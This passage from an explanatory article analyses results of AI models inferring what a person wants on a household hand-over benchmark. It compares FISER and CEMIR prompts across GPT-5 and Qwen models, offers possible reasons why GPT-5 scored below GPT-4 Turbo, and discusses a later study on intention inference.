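Hosseynzadeh and colleagues compared FISER's prompts with CEMIR on 400 episodes of version 2, using four models, from the small Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to GPT-5, and running every episode three times. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of the 16 comparisons by model and level. GPT-5's overall success rate was 28.7 per cent with FISER's prompts and 29.1 per cent with CEMIR, with a confidence interval for the difference of −1.25 to 2.25 percentage points. This interval rules out a large benefit from the pictures on these episodes.

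This result leaves open whether GPT-5 benefits from a separate intention step. CEMIR omits FISER's explicit step, and GPT-5 did just as well with CEMIR as with FISER. Perhaps a model that already reasons before answering gains nothing from being told to name the object first, or perhaps the step and the pictures each helped by the same small amount. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues did not test a condition without either, and they say that separating the effects would require varying each independently.

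### What a stronger model improved

Hosseynzadeh and colleagues' results for each level show where the stronger models did better. These are the success rates in per cent with FISER's prompts:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 21.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 63.3 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.3 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 | 81.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

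Success was 60 points higher for the strongest model than for the weakest on clear requests, 12 points higher at Level 2 and about 4 points higher at Levels 3 and 4. Most of the difference was in finding and delivering an object the woman had described.

Dividing each model's Level 2 score by its Level 1 score gives a rough estimate of how often it understood an ambiguous request, assuming it could carry out clear and ambiguous requests equally well. This share is 12 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 19 for GPT-5-mini and 22 for GPT-5, so understanding improved within that family. At Level 3, the corresponding shares are 7, 11 and 10 per cent. Qwen's share at Level 2 is 28 per cent, but it succeeded so rarely that a few lucky guesses could account for this. A general model can make a separate intention step unnecessary only if its understanding of ambiguous requests improves along with its handling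 of clear ones, and in this experiment it improved much less.

### Why GPT-5 scored below GPT-4 Turbo

With FISER's prompts, GPT-5 scored 81.3, 18.0, 8.0 and 7.3 per cent on the four levels, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo had scored 80, 36, 18 and 17. GPT-5 is unlikely to be only half as good as GPT-4 Turbo at working out what people want, and differences between the two experiments could explain the gap.

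One difference is the choice of episodes. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues took four episodes for each of the 25 goal types at each level, so every type counted equally. Wan and colleagues note that Level 2 of the full data contains many tasks with relatively simple goals. If the GPT-4 Turbo experiment used a random sample, it would have included more of these tasks.

The models' prompts also contained different examples. GPT-4 Turbo's prompt always included the dusty document, with an explanation that linked the woman's actions to her words. GPT-5's prompt included two solved episodes picked at random for each request, and many of these would have illustrated the task less well. For instance, an example of a clear request doesn't show how to use the woman's earlier actions.

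The difference in scoring could matter most. HandMeThat accepts any object that fits the description the woman had in mind. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues counted a success only when the model identified the particular object in the episode's record. Suppose she wants any document from the sofa and there are two. A model that understands her perfectly and picks one at random would always succeed by the first standard and half the time by the second. Rooms hold up to three objects of each kind, so this could happen often. The scoring difference would have less effect at Level 1 if clear requests more often fit only one object, which would help explain why the two models scored about the same there.

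The step limit favored GPT-5, which had up to seven steps compared with four or five in the earlier experiment, so it can't explain why GPT-5 did worse. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues didn't run GPT-4 Turbo on their episodes, so we can't tell how much each of the other differences contributed. The comparison between the two models is therefore much weaker evidence than the comparisons within each study.

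### Newer models and better evidence

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are several releases ahead of it. We can't predict their scores from GPT-5's, particularly on a benchmark where the prompt and the scoring rule may matter as much as the model.

A different test suggests that more recent models do infer intentions well without special training. *HEIR* (2026), a November study of robots that work alongside people, used the open model Gemma-4-31B to infer what a person wanted. The model did worst when it had only the instruction. Adding the robot's view of the scene improved its accuracy considerably, and adding the view from the person's position improved it further. Gemma did better overall than three other open models of similar size, although Qwen3.8-27B was only slightly behind.

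Those views contain facts that the instruction leaves out, such as what is in front of the person, whereas CEMIR's pictures only repeated the text. New evidence about the person may therefore help a model that already reasons well more than a prompt that divides its reasoning into stages. HEIR's test is too different from HandMeThat to show how Gemma would handle "the dusty one". For that instruction, all the evidence is already in the text, and the model has to put it together.
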